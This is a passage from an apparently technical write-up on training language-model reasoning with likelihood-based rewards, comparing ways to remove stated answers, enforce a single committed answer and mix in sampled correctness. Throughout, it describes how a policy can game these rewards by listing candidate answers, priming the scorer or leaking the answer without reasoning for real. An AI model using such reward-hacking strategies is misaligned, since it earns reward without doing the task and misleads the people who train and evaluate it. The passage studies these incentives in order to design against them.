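**Removing stated answers.** Deleting exact matches, as the SR measure does, leaves "1.6" when the answer is "8/5". If the answer is 2, it also deletes every other 2 in the working. *Hide to Guide* (2026), which studies a related setting where the policy trains with expert solutions in its prompt, replaces all integers, decimals and fractions in those solutions with placeholders, because intermediate values can also reveal the answer. Under a likelihood reward, removing the numbers would force the scorer to redo the calculation, so the reward would depend partly on the scorer's arithmetic. The policy could also drop the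 reasoning more easily, because it would help the scorer less.

If the program deletes only the reference answer from a list of candidates, the scorer can still copy the wrong ones, so naming them lowers the reward. This discourages lists, but it also penalises a policy that tries a wrong value and correctly rejects it. The leak penalty in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* does not change the text, but under a likelihood reward it would penalise the best reasoning along with the leaks.

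A simple format rule can require the policy to commit to one answer. The parser in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives format credit only to a response with exactly one reasoning span followed by one answer span. The reasoning span can still contain a list of answers, though. And in methods that swap in the reference answer before scoring, such as *GeneralThinker*, the policy's own answer has no effect on the likelihood reward.

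The designer could give the commitment an effect by including it in the scorer's input. This would discourage hedging, but the policy would still have an incentive to list the options and then choose one, the strategy that earned the highest mean-token-probability reward in the five-token example. The change would also prevent the policy from expressing partial confidence, even when uncertainty is justified.

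**Mixing in sampled correctness.** Here the policy also writes an answer, and the reward becomes

(1 − w) × likelihood reward + w × correctness

where correctness is 1 or 0 and w is its weight. In the five-token example, an undecided list earns about 0.30 more than naming the favourite under the mean-token-probability reward, but its sampled answers are right 25% of the time instead of 40%. Naming the favourite becomes the better strategy only when w is above about 0.67. A list followed by a choice gives the same final answer as the choice alone, so it keeps an advantage at any weight below 1.

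Priming persists for a similar reason. If all eight rollouts for a question are right, or all are wrong, correctness doesn't distinguish them, so GRPO ranks them by their likelihood rewards alone. Xu and colleagues' rubric gates avoid this when every rollout fails.

The mixture also loses much of the benefit of likelihood rewards, because it again requires sampling an answer and checking it. When only one wording counts as correct, adding it to the sequence-probability reward would add noise but no new incentive, because of the equivalence that Zhou and colleagues proved. Correctness also doesn't show how the policy reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* points out that matching the final answer can't distinguish a derivation from a successful search, and recommends penalising the process as well as the outcome.
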